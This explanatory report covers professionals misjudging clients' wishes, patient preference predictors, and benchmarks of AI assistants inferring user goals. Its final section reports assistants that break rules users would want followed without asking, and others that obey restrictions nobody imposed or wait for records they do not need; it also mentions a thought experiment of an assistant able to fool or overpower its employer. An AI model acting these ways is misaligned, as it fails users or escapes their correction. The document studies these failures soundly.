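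When advisers kept their own investments at the firm, their portfolios were the strongest predictor of how much risk their clients took. Foerster and colleagues conclude that an adviser sees clients as sharing his preferences and beliefs, whatever the clients are actually like. The adviser's beliefs may matter more than his preferences. His identity had an even greater effect on how much of a client's share investment was in Canadian companies, and including it raised the explained variation from 4% to 28%. Probably few clients have strong personal reasons to want more or fewer Canadian shares, so this looks more like advisers applying their own view of the market to everyone. An adviser could do that while knowing that a client is nervous about risk.

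### When one's own preference is a good guide

Projection isn't always a mistake. Suppose that a doctor has to guess whether a patient wants a treatment and knows nothing about her. He knows that 80% of people, doctors and patients alike, feel the same way about it, but not whether they want it or refuse it. His own preference is then useful evidence, because he is probably in the majority. If he assumes that the patient agrees with him, he will be right when both are in the majority or both are in the minority:

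(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

That is much better than the 50% he would get by tossing a coin, and it is the best he can do with no other information. The table shows what happens when the shares change.

| Situation | Doctors who want the treatment | Patients who want it | Right by projecting | Right by guessing what most patients want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and patients mostly agree | 80% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
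| Patients are evenly split | 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Doctors and patients mostly disagree | 30% | 80% | 38% | 80% |

Projection, or assuming that a patient wants what the doctor would want, is no more accurate than a coin toss when patients are evenly split, and less accurate when most doctors want something different from most patients. In the table, it is never more accurate than assuming that each patient wants what most patients want.

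Druley, Ditto and colleagues (1993), in *Physicians Predictions of Elderly Outpatients’ Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatment*, asked 17 physicians in Ohio to predict the wishes of 57 patients aged 65 or over. In one scenario the patient was in a coma with little chance of recovery, and 45 of the 57 (79%) would have refused resuscitation. The physicians predicted correctly in 72% of cases. A physician who would have refused resuscitation himself, and simply assumed that every patient felt the same, would have been right in 79%.

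But that physician would have been wrong about all 12 patients who didn't refuse, and his kappa would have been 0. The physicians' actual kappa was 0.10, which is hardly better and could be due to chance. Projection is therefore most defensible when a patient can't answer and nobody knows what patients like her usually want, and a doctor has no reason to rely on it if she can answer.

### Choosing for someone else

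An experiment found that American primary care physicians don't always recommend what they would choose for themselves, as they would if they simply projected their own preferences onto patients. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, gave each physician one of two scenarios about a life-threatening illness. In both, one treatment offered a better chance of survival but could have unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned physicians either to imagine being the patient and choose a treatment, or to recommend one to a patient.

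In a study reported by MJA InSight+ (2011), an Australian medical news site, physicians were randomly assigned to choose a treatment for themselves or recommend one to a patient. Those choosing for themselves were more likely to accept a higher risk of death in return for fewer complications. Because the assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to be due to one group being more cautious to begin with. A patient who asks "what would you do?" may therefore get a different answer from one who asks "what do you recommend?"

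The experiment doesn't show which answer would suit the patient better, since no patients took part. MJA InSight+ suggests that people may make better decisions for others than for themselves. A doctor choosing for himself may give too much weight to a vivid but unlikely side effect. Or a doctor making a recommendation may favour survival out of caution, even for a patient who dreads the side effects more than the doctor would. In the side-by-side studies of cancer, patients gave more weight to benefits than physicians did, which suggests that favouring survival would often be closer to what patients want, though it would still be wrong for patients like Susan.

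People can also misjudge how much risk someone else would take. Hsee and Weber (1997), in *A Fundamental Prediction Error*, asked 99 students in Chicago to choose between a certain sum, from $400 to $1,600, and a coin toss for $2,000 or nothing. The students were mostly cautious themselves but predicted that another American student would take more risks. In a later experiment, a $50 prize for perfect predictions didn't remove this difference.

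The difference did disappear when students made predictions about the person sitting next to them. Hsee and Weber's explanation is that people feel their own dread of risk strongly but can't easily imagine a stranger feeling it. They therefore predict something between their own attitude and indifference to risk:

Prediction = (w × own attitude) + ((1 − w) × neutral attitude)

Here *w* is the weight they give to their own feelings, which is larger for someone they can see. The researchers' scale runs from 1 (very cautious) to 8 (very adventurous), with a neutral point of 4.5. A student who scores 2.5 would predict 3.5 for an unseen stranger if *w* is 0.5, and 2.7 for her neighbour, close to her own score, if *w* is 0.9.

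*Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* supports this explanation with four further experiments. People underestimated others' caution in situations where most people are cautious, and underestimated their risk-taking in situations where most people take risks. The error is thus a general tendency to expect others to have milder feelings about risk, rather than a belief that other people like taking risks.

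Seeing the other person removes the average error, but it doesn't make individual predictions accurate. If the neighbour in the example scores 6, a prediction of 2.7 is further off than one of 3.5. The students had mostly replaced the assumption that others are fairly neutral with the assumption that others are like themselves, without learning anything about their neighbours' attitudes to risk. Similarly, a doctor who has met a patient may feel that he understands her when he is mainly relying on his own feelings.

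None of these experiments on risk tested professionals with their own clients. The unseen stranger is probably most like the average patient whom guideline writers have in mind, and the neighbour most like the patient in the consulting room. If the results carry over, guideline writers would underestimate how strongly patients feel about risk, while doctors in the clinic would tend to assume that a patient shares the doctor's feelings about it.

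### Nobody reports the error

Most people who repeatedly make the same kind of judgement get better at it if they learn how each one turned out. Professionals seldom learn whether they judged a client's preferences correctly, because the errors produce no visible sign. Mulley and colleagues add that evidence of large gaps between what patients want and what doctors think they want "barely creates a ripple" when they show it to doctors. They suggest that doctors may think patients too uninformed to know what is good for them, or that medical training covers preferences too little. If so, feedback alone might not be enough, because doctors would also have to care about it.

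Druley and colleagues ran a small study of whether feedback improves physicians' predictions. A week before each appointment, the physician predicted whether the patient would want resuscitation and artificial feeding in a coma and in severe dementia. The physician then asked the patient and learned whether the four predictions were right. On average, physicians were right 45% of the time for their first patient and 80% by their third. Accuracy stayed near that level afterwards. But physicians who had known a patient longer were not detectably more accurate, and experienced physicians did worse than trainees (61% against 71%). Physicians apparently learned little about these wishes from ordinary experience, although the study was too small to rule out some benefit.

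The improvement is less impressive given that patients refused treatment 77% of the time across all four questions. A physician who always predicted refusal would have done almost as well as the physicians did after feedback. As the physicians interviewed more patients, they also became more likely to predict that patients would refuse artificial feeding, though the patients' actual wishes showed no such trend. The physicians had probably learned what most patients want rather than how to recognise the exceptions, which is still useful, especially for a doctor who started at 45%.

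The study had no control group, and physicians interviewed only three patients on average, so the later results come from fewer physicians. Discussing death with patients may also have helped, apart from the feedback. No randomised trial has been found that compared professionals who received regular feedback on their guesses with others who received none.

Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for this feedback. A news report in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, described British research suggesting that patient surveys might not reveal when doctors interrupt or fail to ask questions. Most of the women in Keating's study who had too much or too little say were still very satisfied with their treatment choice, so a surgeon who saw only those scores would have little reason to suspect a problem. But no study has been found that compares satisfaction scores with professionals' recorded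 guesses, so nobody knows how many errors the scores miss.

Financial clients face the same difficulty. In a German survey cited by Haliassos (2024), 97% of adults expected advisers to tailor recommendations to each person. The Canadian clients received limited tailoring and paid more than 2.7% of their assets in fees each year. They could see what their investments earned, but not what an adviser who understood them would have recommended.

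### What each cause calls for

If professionals go wrong because they don't ask, the remedy is to tell clients that there is a choice and ask what matters to them before recommending anything. Decision aids don't ensure this. In the recorded visits, clinicians asked about patients' concerns in 34% of visits with an aid and 37% without one, although they may have discussed preferences later in the visit. It is also unclear how much a routine question at the start would achieve. In *Agenda-setting in the clinical encounter*, Sierpe, Yen and colleagues (2024) planned a systematic review because the benefits of agenda-setting interventions for patients were still uncertain. Doctors also have to interpret what people say correctly, and paediatricians often mistook parents' questions for demands for antibiotics.

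Professionals who project their own preferences onto clients need other evidence of what those clients want. The best evidence is what the client says they want, which a doctor could write down before forming a recommendation. If the client can't answer, figures on what similar people want are a better starting point than the doctor's own wishes, though they will be wrong for anyone who doesn't want what the majority wants. A financial firm could compare advisers' portfolios with their clients' and ask advisers to justify any close match that the clients' circumstances don't explain.

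What a doctor would choose for himself can differ from what he would recommend to a patient. If she asks what he would do, he can answer, then explain which of his priorities led to that choice and ask whether she shares them. Hsee and Weber hope that people will predict better once they know about the error, but they didn't test this. Their experiment with prize money suggests that wanting to be right isn't enough to correct the error.

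Professionals could correct errors that nobody reports only if they recorded their guesses and then compared them with what informed clients say. The routine check that Mulley and colleagues propose would record what informed patients say, and one more question would record the doctor's guess. Neither step would help a client whose lawyer already knows the client wants an apology but asks for money anyway.

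## Predicting patients' wishes by machine

People who guess an incapacitated patient's wishes from their own would usually do at least as well by assuming that she wants what most people want. A patient preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that refines this assumption by using the wishes of similar people, or things the patient wrote, to estimate what she would have chosen. In the first test of a working predictor, the best model predicted wishes about resuscitation better than people's partners did, but it was probably only about five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the majority's answer. Language models can also advise on patients who can still speak. In a small test in 2026, they always acknowledged what the patient valued but often changed their advice only slightly in response.

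### Estimating a wish from a survey

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed the predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would first ask many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in imaginary situations. A statistical model would then estimate how these traits relate to the choices. When a patient could no longer decide, staff would enter her traits and the model would give the probability that she would want a particular treatment.

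*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) gives the example of a young woman in a coma. The model might indicate that most young women of similar background would not want continued tube feeding in her condition. That would be a reasonable first guess about her wishes, if her views are not too unusual for someone like her.

Rid and Wendler described three possible roles for the prediction. Doctors and relatives could use it as one more thing to discuss. It could be a weak default, which they would follow unless the surrogate objected, or a strong default, which they would follow unless they had compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Relatives could easily ignore a wrong prediction in a discussion, but under a strong default they would have to show why it was wrong.

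Knowing a trait increases the share of correct guesses only if it changes the best guess for some patients. Suppose that 65% of people want resuscitation and that half of them are under 75. If 75% of the younger half and 55% of the older half want it, the best guess is "wants it" for everyone. The model would be right 65% of the time, exactly as if it had ignored age. If the shares are 85% and 45%, the best guess for the older half is "doesn't want it", and accuracy rises to

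(0.5 × 0.85) + (0.5 × 0.55) = 0.70

Even in the first case, the probabilities would be useful, because a family told 55% has more reason to look for other evidence than a family told 75%.

### The first working test

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built models to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of older people. The simplest model used demographic facts such as age and sex. A second also used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third added personal details, such as how much people cared about not being a burden or not dying alone, and how often they prayed.

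The researchers tested each model on people it had not learned from. They divided the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had been the test group. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than participants' partners.

The partners' accuracy was about 58%, according to Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode in which an AI researcher and an emergency doctor discuss the paper from memory. Judging these results also requires knowing how many people wanted resuscitation, and the closest figure comes from another paper. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that 65.2% of 1,469 people aged 58 and over in the same Swiss survey wanted it.

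| Who or what guesses | Share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Partners | About 58% |
| Model with demographic facts only | Above 60% |
| Someone who always guesses "wants resuscitation" | About 65% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The demographic model's figure also comes from the podcast. If these numbers are roughly right, the demographic model may have been no more accurate than always guessing the majority answer, and the best model was about five points more accurate. The best model did learn something about individuals, though. If it predicted a wish for resuscitation about as often as people reported one, its kappa would be about 0.35, close to the 0.37 for physicians in SUPPORT.

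The 58% figure may understate how much partners know. Many partners answered "don't know", according to Code & Cure, and the figure may count those answers as wrong. The models always gave an answer. Counting "don't know" as wrong would lower the accuracy of SUPPORT's physicians from 71% to 53%. Only about 800 participants had a partner in the study, so the accuracy figures for the models and the partners may not cover the same people.

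*I Wish I Knew*, another analysis of the Swiss survey, compared what 667 people thought their partners wanted at the end of life with what the partners reported. The share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question, although more than 80% of people felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt this way were more often right. A predictor might help most when a partner says they don't know, and least when the couple have discussed the matter, but Starke's overall comparison can't test this.

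The models also predicted what people said in a survey, which may differ from what they would want if informed. Only 9.3% of the older Swiss respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjusting for health and other differences. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making*, hospital patients were 1.37 times as likely to choose a do-not-resuscitate order after a conversation that covered the expected outcomes. A model could therefore predict survey answers perfectly and still recommend resuscitation for many people who would refuse it if they knew the odds. Researchers could avoid this by informing respondents before asking what they want and training the model on those answers.

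### A model tuned on the patient's own words

Critics of Rid and Wendler objected that group statistics don't show a patient's own values or reasons. In reply, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor. It would be a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would fine-tune the model (train it further) on the patient's emails, blog posts, social media posts and medical records, so that it produced the kind of thing she would write. Doctors and relatives could ask it whether she would want a treatment. She could also prepare better material in advance, for example by answering questions about imaginary illnesses or taking part in a discrete choice experiment.

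Two years later, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they were working on a prototype of this predictor but had not finished or formally tested it. They cite the Swiss study as a promising early result, but it supports them only a little, because Starke's team used survey answers rather than people's own writings and did not use a fine-tuned language model. Personal details may have raised the accuracy, but according to the podcast, demographic facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions most.

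Two members of the Swiss team, Starke and Jox, had earlier opposed the personalised predictor. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), they pointed out that language models sometimes give inconsistent answers and are sensitive to how a question is framed, and they doubted that such a model could apply the reasoning behind a patient's preferences. The first prototype, which they went on to build, did not use language models and so did not contradict their criticism, though Earp and colleagues find their involvement ironic.

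Earp and colleagues' main evidence that a language model could work is a study in which a model used interviews with people to predict their attitudes, values and preferences. They describe its accuracy as about 85%. The study did not concern medical decisions, and Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, notes that its researchers supplied the text of each interview when they questioned the model. A fine-tuned model answers without the text, using only what it retained from training, and she expects it to be less accurate. The defenders could use the interview method instead, although years of emails might be too long for a model to process at once.

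### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani's main argument is a dilemma. Either a patient's digital records contain evidence of what she would want, or they don't. If she once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, the family should read that message. A fine-tuned model would at best paraphrase it, without telling them when she wrote it, to whom, or whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model would still answer, using patterns from the general text it was first trained on. Like the output of Rid and Wendler's predictor, its answer would be a guess based on other people, but it would sound like her, and a distressed family could easily mistake it for her own view.

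She proposes a retrieval tool instead. It would search the patient's records for relevant statements and quote them with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The relatives and doctors would decide how much weight to give each statement.

The second half of the dilemma is more convincing than the first. There is often some evidence of a person's wishes but no clear statement. A patient may have made hundreds of small remarks about independence, pain and hospitals. None would settle the matter alone, but a model might combine them better than a tired relative reading a list. The retrieval tool also has to select the relevant remarks, so it could mislead a family by leaving one out. But a family can check a quotation against their memory of the patient, and has no similar way to check a fine-tuned model's answer.

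If a patient left no evidence of her wishes and her relatives don't know what she wanted, a well-tested estimate based on similar people could still be more accurate than their guess. For such patients, the original predictor has an advantage over the personalised one because everyone can see that its answer comes from group statistics.

To compare the approaches, researchers could ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would want. They would then give these people's relatives retrieved quotations, a model's prediction or nothing, and see whose guesses were most accurate. Earp and colleagues favour this kind of test with imaginary situations. They also suggest studying patients who are close to losing the ability to decide, and comparing predictions with what these patients say shortly before they lose it and, if they recover, afterwards.

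### Does a correct guess respect the patient?

Some critics would object even to a perfectly accurate predictor. In their view, respecting a patient means deciding for reasons she would accept, and she might be appalled to learn that doctors stopped treatment because of her age and religion. A review of 16 publications on AI predictors, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025), found more arguments against the predictors than for them. Other objections were that the models may reproduce biases in medical data, expose private information and push families out of the decision.

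Most people don't seem to share the objection to group statistics. Refolo and colleagues cite a survey by Wendler and others in which 1,169 people imagined losing the ability to make decisions after a car accident. Of these, 78.9% wanted doctors to use a predictor and 15.2% were opposed. In a study of 26 people who had made decisions for a relative, 21 were in favour. These people were judging an imaginary tool, and some might have changed their minds on learning that it could be wrong about three patients in ten. Even so, if most patients want a predictor, it would be odd to withhold it from everyone out of respect for patients.

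The 15.2% have a stronger claim, because using a predictor on them would go against their wishes about how others should decide for them, even if it correctly predicted the treatment they wanted. Doctors could avoid this by asking people in advance whether they would accept a predictor, but anyone who can answer that question could also say what treatment they would want.

Funer and Hempeler take a similar view. They think researchers should put at least as much effort into helping people record their wishes as into predicting them. They argue that a recorded wish is better evidence, because the patient actually formed and expressed it. It is also a decision. A person who signs a refusal of treatment exercises her right to choose, whereas even a correct prediction of that refusal only describes what she would probably have done.

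The defenders agree that an explicit instruction should come first and that respecting a patient involves more than satisfying her preferences. The remaining disagreement is largely about where to spend time and money. Funer and Hempeler concede that many programmes to encourage planning have struggled to attract people, and even a very successful one would leave some patients without a usable instruction. For those patients, the choice is between a prediction from a surrogate, one from a model, and some combination of the two.

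One proposal is to use a predictor before the patient loses the ability to decide. Earp and colleagues credit Ballantyne and Style with the idea that a personalised model could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. This answers much of the criticism, because the result would be the patient's own decision, and every correction would show where the model had been wrong. But people might approve a plausible draft without thinking about it, and the directive would then record the model's prediction rather than the patient's own decision.

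### Advice for patients who can state their values

A patient who can say what she wants doesn't need a machine to predict it, but her doctor may still ask a language model for advice and tell it what she values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested whether stating a patient's values changes the model's advice. He gave four models two cases based on real medical notes, one about a patient having chemotherapy and one about a patient with chest discomfort. Each case had 13 versions, one with no stated preferences and 12 that each added a statement, such as that quality of life matters more than length of life. The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

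The models reported taking the patient's values into account every time. Their ratings moved by an average of between 0.5 and 1.1 points, which is 13% to 27% of the four-point maximum. (Basu also gives the range as 3% to 7%, which doesn't fit his own figures.)

| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change, as a share of the maximum | Changed in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
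| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 75% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 100% |

A small change isn't necessarily a fault. A model that already rates its advice at 2 can move only one point towards gentler treatment, or 25% of the supposed maximum. In some cases the right treatment may be much the same whatever the patient values. The direction of the change is more informative, and three of the four models failed to move in the expected direction at least a quarter of the time. But Basu used only two cases, ran each version once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice, so the differences between models could easily disappear in a larger test.

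To try to fix the problem, Basu told GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about the heart case, but its ratings then moved slightly less than before. Making it score every treatment option against those values raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, though this could be due to chance. A doctor who reads "given your wish to avoid side effects" at the top of a recommendation should therefore not assume that the wish affected the recommendation.

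In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) examined the values that models themselves bring to a decision. They wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians checked each one. Every dilemma offered two medically reasonable options, such as detaining a psychiatric patient or discharging him. Twenty-five American physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times.

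In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option had the support of more than 70% of the physicians. But a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its answers varied no more where the physicians were divided than where they agreed.

To infer priorities from these choices, the researchers used a model much like the one behind a discrete choice experiment. They recorded whether each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or doesn't affect (0) four values: the patient's autonomy, her benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. The difference between the two options on each value, multiplied by a weight and added up, gives the log of the odds of choosing the first option:

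log odds = (a × autonomy) + (b × benefit) + (h × avoiding harm) + (j × justice)

Suppose detention violates autonomy and discharge promotes it, so detention scores 2 points lower on autonomy. If someone's weight on autonomy is 0.5, this difference alone multiplies the odds that they choose detention by e^−1, or about 0.37.

Most models' priorities fell within the physicians' range, but this is only mildly reassuring because that range is probably too wide. Each physician gave only 50 answers, and the priorities of 14 of the 25 could not be distinguished from equal weights on all four values. The weights also depend on how people label the options, and physicians who relabelled them agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

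The study compares models with physicians, so it doesn't show whether either would give a particular patient what she wants. A physician whose priorities differ from hers may serve her no better than a model. But she can ask another physician, who will quite often give different advice. If both physicians relied on the same model, they would probably give her the same advice.

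## What the record implies for AI assistants that infer goals

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what she wants, even if it sometimes misjudges what that is. Doctors and lawyers also misjudge what their clients want, and people keep hiring them, so users could perhaps tolerate the same mistake from AI assistants. The evidence on professionals only partly supports this argument, because clients rarely learn of the mistakes they seem to tolerate. AI assistants also make many such mistakes. In several recent tests they rarely asked users any questions, and in one of the most detailed, the best assistant satisfied all of the user's preferences in fewer than 30% of cases.

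### Trying to do what a person wants

Christiano gives the example of an assistant who thinks his employer likes apples and buys her some, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour because the assistant is trying to get her what she wants. Knowing more about her would make him a better assistant but not a more aligned one. Christiano called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. In the same interview, he pictured AI systems doing everything that people now do for each other.

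By this definition, a surgeon who sincerely tried to give Susan what she wanted, but misjudged it, was aligned with her. McCoy's lawyer, who knowingly overrode his client's wishes, probably wasn't aligned with him, unless what McCoy wanted means what he would have wanted if he had understood the evidence better. The definition doesn't settle this, and Christiano admits that "what H wants", where H is the person, still needs clarifying. He accepts that errors of understanding can do harm, but leaves them out of the definition because he considers them much less urgent than getting the system to try to do what the person wants.

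An aligned assistant would also try to ask when its user would want it to. Christiano says it should weigh how much the decision matters to her, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. He gives no formula, but a simple version would have the assistant ask whenever

(1 − c) × L > a

where *c* is the chance that its guess is right, *L* is what a wrong guess would cost the user and *a* is what the interruption would cost her. Suppose that an interruption costs 50 cents. If the assistant is 80% sure about the apples and the wrong fruit would cost $1, guessing costs 20 cents on average, so it shouldn't ask. If it is about to book a $400 flight that nobody can cancel, it should ask unless it is almost 99.9% sure.

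The rule depends on the assistant knowing how reliable its guesses are. If it is 99.9% sure about the flight, it will expect to lose only 40 cents by guessing and will book without asking. If such guesses are right 70% of the time, the expected loss is $120. Christiano accepts that an aligned assistant may misjudge when to ask. An assistant that never hears about its wrong guesses would have no way to correct its confidence, and professionals are often in this position.

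### Do people tolerate the mistakes or miss them?

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses human examples to argue for tolerating some misalignment. People hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and rely on doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the professional's competence helps them more than the difference in values harms them. A competent enough AI assistant could be worth using for the same reason.

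An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that a patient choosing alone would pick the treatment that suits her 40% of the time, because she doesn't understand the medicine. Her doctor judges the medicine correctly 95% of the time and her preferences 70% of the time. If he has to get both right, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, he will choose suitably in

0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5%

of cases. She should use him, even though he misreads her almost a third of the time.

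Herrmann and colleagues prove that an idealised decision-maker should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an assistant only if she would agree with its ranking of the options once she learned what it believes and values. This requires close to perfect alignment. If she delegates a narrower set of decisions, she can disagree with the assistant about a good deal and still benefit. Their result therefore supports tolerating mistakes more from an assistant that books flights than from one that manages all of a person's affairs.

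Another weakness of the human examples is that people who keep using a professional are not thereby accepting errors they haven't noticed. An investor can see the adviser's fee and a patient can see that the appointment is short, so both can decide that the help is worth it. Susan didn't know that her surgeon had misread her, so she never decided that his skill was worth that risk. A direct test would be to tell clients about such errors and ask whether they would accept them in return for the professional's help, but no such study has been found.

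A better defence of tolerating these misjudgements is that most professional help still serves the people who receive it, whether or not they notice the errors. Physicians in SUPPORT were usually right about patients' resuscitation preferences when both doctor and patient gave a definite answer, and most women with breast cancer who named a preferred operation apparently had it. Even a patient whose doctor misjudges her preferences is often better off than she would be with no doctor.

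This is a good reason to use imperfect help, but the help is still worth improving. The patient would be right to use the doctor even if he were 70% accurate about her preferences and chose suitably in 66.5% of cases. If asking her raised that accuracy to 90%, he would choose suitably in 85.5% of cases.

The defence also assumes that people can limit the damage. A patient who learns in time that her surgeon has misread her can refuse the operation. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies how interactions with AI agents fail, warns that assistants working in the background give users fewer chances to see what is happening. They may return control only after a consequential action, which the user may be unable to undo. *Reframing misaligned AGI’s* offers a more extreme thought experiment about future systems, in which a well-meaning assistant has learned about human values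 from Wikipedia and could easily fool or overpower its employer. Tolerating misunderstandings would be much riskier if nobody could overrule the assistant.

### ACCORD: four kinds of preference

Most earlier tests of AI assistants gave the assistant either complete instructions or a user whose fixed preferences it could learn by asking. *ACCORD* (August 2026) covers four kinds of preference and illustrates them with a request to book a flight to New York.

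| Kind of preference | Example | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated | The user forgets to give her dates | Ask |
| Flexible | She would accept a layover but not a higher price | Find out what she would give up |
| Unachievable | Her budget rules out every flight | Tell her and agree on an alternative |
| Formed only when information appears | She realises that she needs checked luggage when she sees a flight that includes it | Show her the information |

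The test has 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. In shopping, the assistant searches a simulated store of about 1.2 million products and buys one for a user with five preferences on average. In travel, it makes two to four bookings for a user with about 11 preferences, choosing each from about 14 options.

A language model, GPT-5.1, plays the user under strict rules. It reveals an unstated preference only if the assistant asks about it, and a second choice only if the assistant reports that the first is unavailable. It reveals a newly formed preference only if the assistant mentions the relevant feature, so a general question such as "anything else?" does not elicit it.

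The researchers ran five models with two prompts. One was a standard prompt, and the other required the models to consider their uncertainty before each step and state whether to raise it with the user. The table shows how often each model satisfied every preference.

| Model | Shopping, standard prompt | Shopping, uncertainty prompt | Travel, standard prompt | Travel, uncertainty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
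| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.7% | 29.1% | 21.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.0% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.7% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

These figures understate how well the assistants satisfy preferences, because missing one preference counts as failing the whole task. An assistant that satisfied each preference 80% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all five in a shopping task 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and all 11 in a travel task 9% of the time (0.8¹¹). Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied about 76% of preferences in shopping and 81% in travel, with only completed tasks counted and partial credit given for flexible preferences.

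The uncertainty prompt did not consistently help. Three models did slightly better with it in shopping, but differences of one to three points could easily be due to chance with 100 scenarios. All five models did worse with it in travel. The weaker models tended to ask too many questions and run out of turns. Llama completed 95.7% of travel tasks with the standard prompt but only 22.5% with the uncertainty prompt.

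Assistants did best on unstated and flexible preferences, though a missed flexible preference still earned partial credit. In shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 on unstated preferences but only 0.23 on those that form when information appears. These newly formed preferences were the hardest for every model in shopping. According to the paper, the same was true in travel, but three of the five models did slightly worse there on unachievable preferences with the standard prompt.

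High scores on unstated preferences don't prove that the assistants found out what users wanted. DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages in at least half of the shopping tasks it completed with the standard prompt, yet it scored 0.71 on unstated preferences. It must have satisfied many of them by luck or by choosing what suits most shoppers. *ACCORD* doesn't report how an assistant that never asked would score, so its results, like an agreement rate without a kappa, lack a baseline.

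Real users would also behave less predictably than GPT-5.1 following a script. Some would volunteer their size or budget and make the task easier, while others would give vague or contradictory answers. None of the five models is still its developer's newest, so the scores may understate what current assistants can do.

### Hidden goals in newer and older models

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in October: two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory. One version gave full instructions. The others made the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous, or left that information out. Each model ran in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions. Each combination was run three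 times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

With full instructions, the assistants completed the task without breaking a constraint in 76.5% of runs. The table shows the results for the other versions.

| What the instructions lacked | Success when it was ambiguous | Success when it was missing | Estimated success when it was missing, if someone had answered the assistant's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
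| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The last row resembles what happened to Susan. When nobody stated the constraints, the assistants still completed the task in 77.5% of runs, which would have satisfied someone checking only whether the work was done. But every completed run broke a rule the user would have wanted followed. Scoring them zero is harsh, since they had no instruction to obey, but they could have asked what they were allowed to do.

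The assistants rarely asked the user questions. In three harnesses, they did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on average, and in the fourth, in 26.6%. Nobody answered these questions during the test, so an assistant that stopped to ask would usually have failed. The last column of the table estimates how the assistants would have done with answers, by replacing the runs that contained a question with the same assistant's results under full instructions. This estimate assumes that a single question would have brought all the missing information.

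Finding out what a user needs doesn't ensure that an assistant acts on it. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six systems responsibility for simulated people's affairs over 60 days, without listing the 192 problems they had to notice and resolve. In one, an insurer reports a premium as unpaid although the bank records contain a receipt. The share of problems resolved ranged from 23.6% for Grok to 61.6% for Astra, OpenAI's newest model in any of these tests, though Astra ran in a different setup from the others. DeepSeek looked at a relevant source for more of the problems than Astra did (96.5% compared with 85.1%) but resolved only 48.3%.

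In 49.5% of the failures in *OptionWorld*, the assistant had obtained the main facts before the deadline. Some assistants then waited for another record they didn't need, or obeyed a restriction nobody had imposed. This pattern resembles the failed intervention in SUPPORT. *OptionWorld* mostly tests whether assistants notice and solve practical problems, so it offers less evidence about how well they judge what a user values.

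Two other tests used smaller or older models. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) used planning puzzles in which a person leaves some goals unstated because she is mistaken about how the assistant will act. They compare this to a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to use her credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from her current account, and she has to pay overdraft fees.

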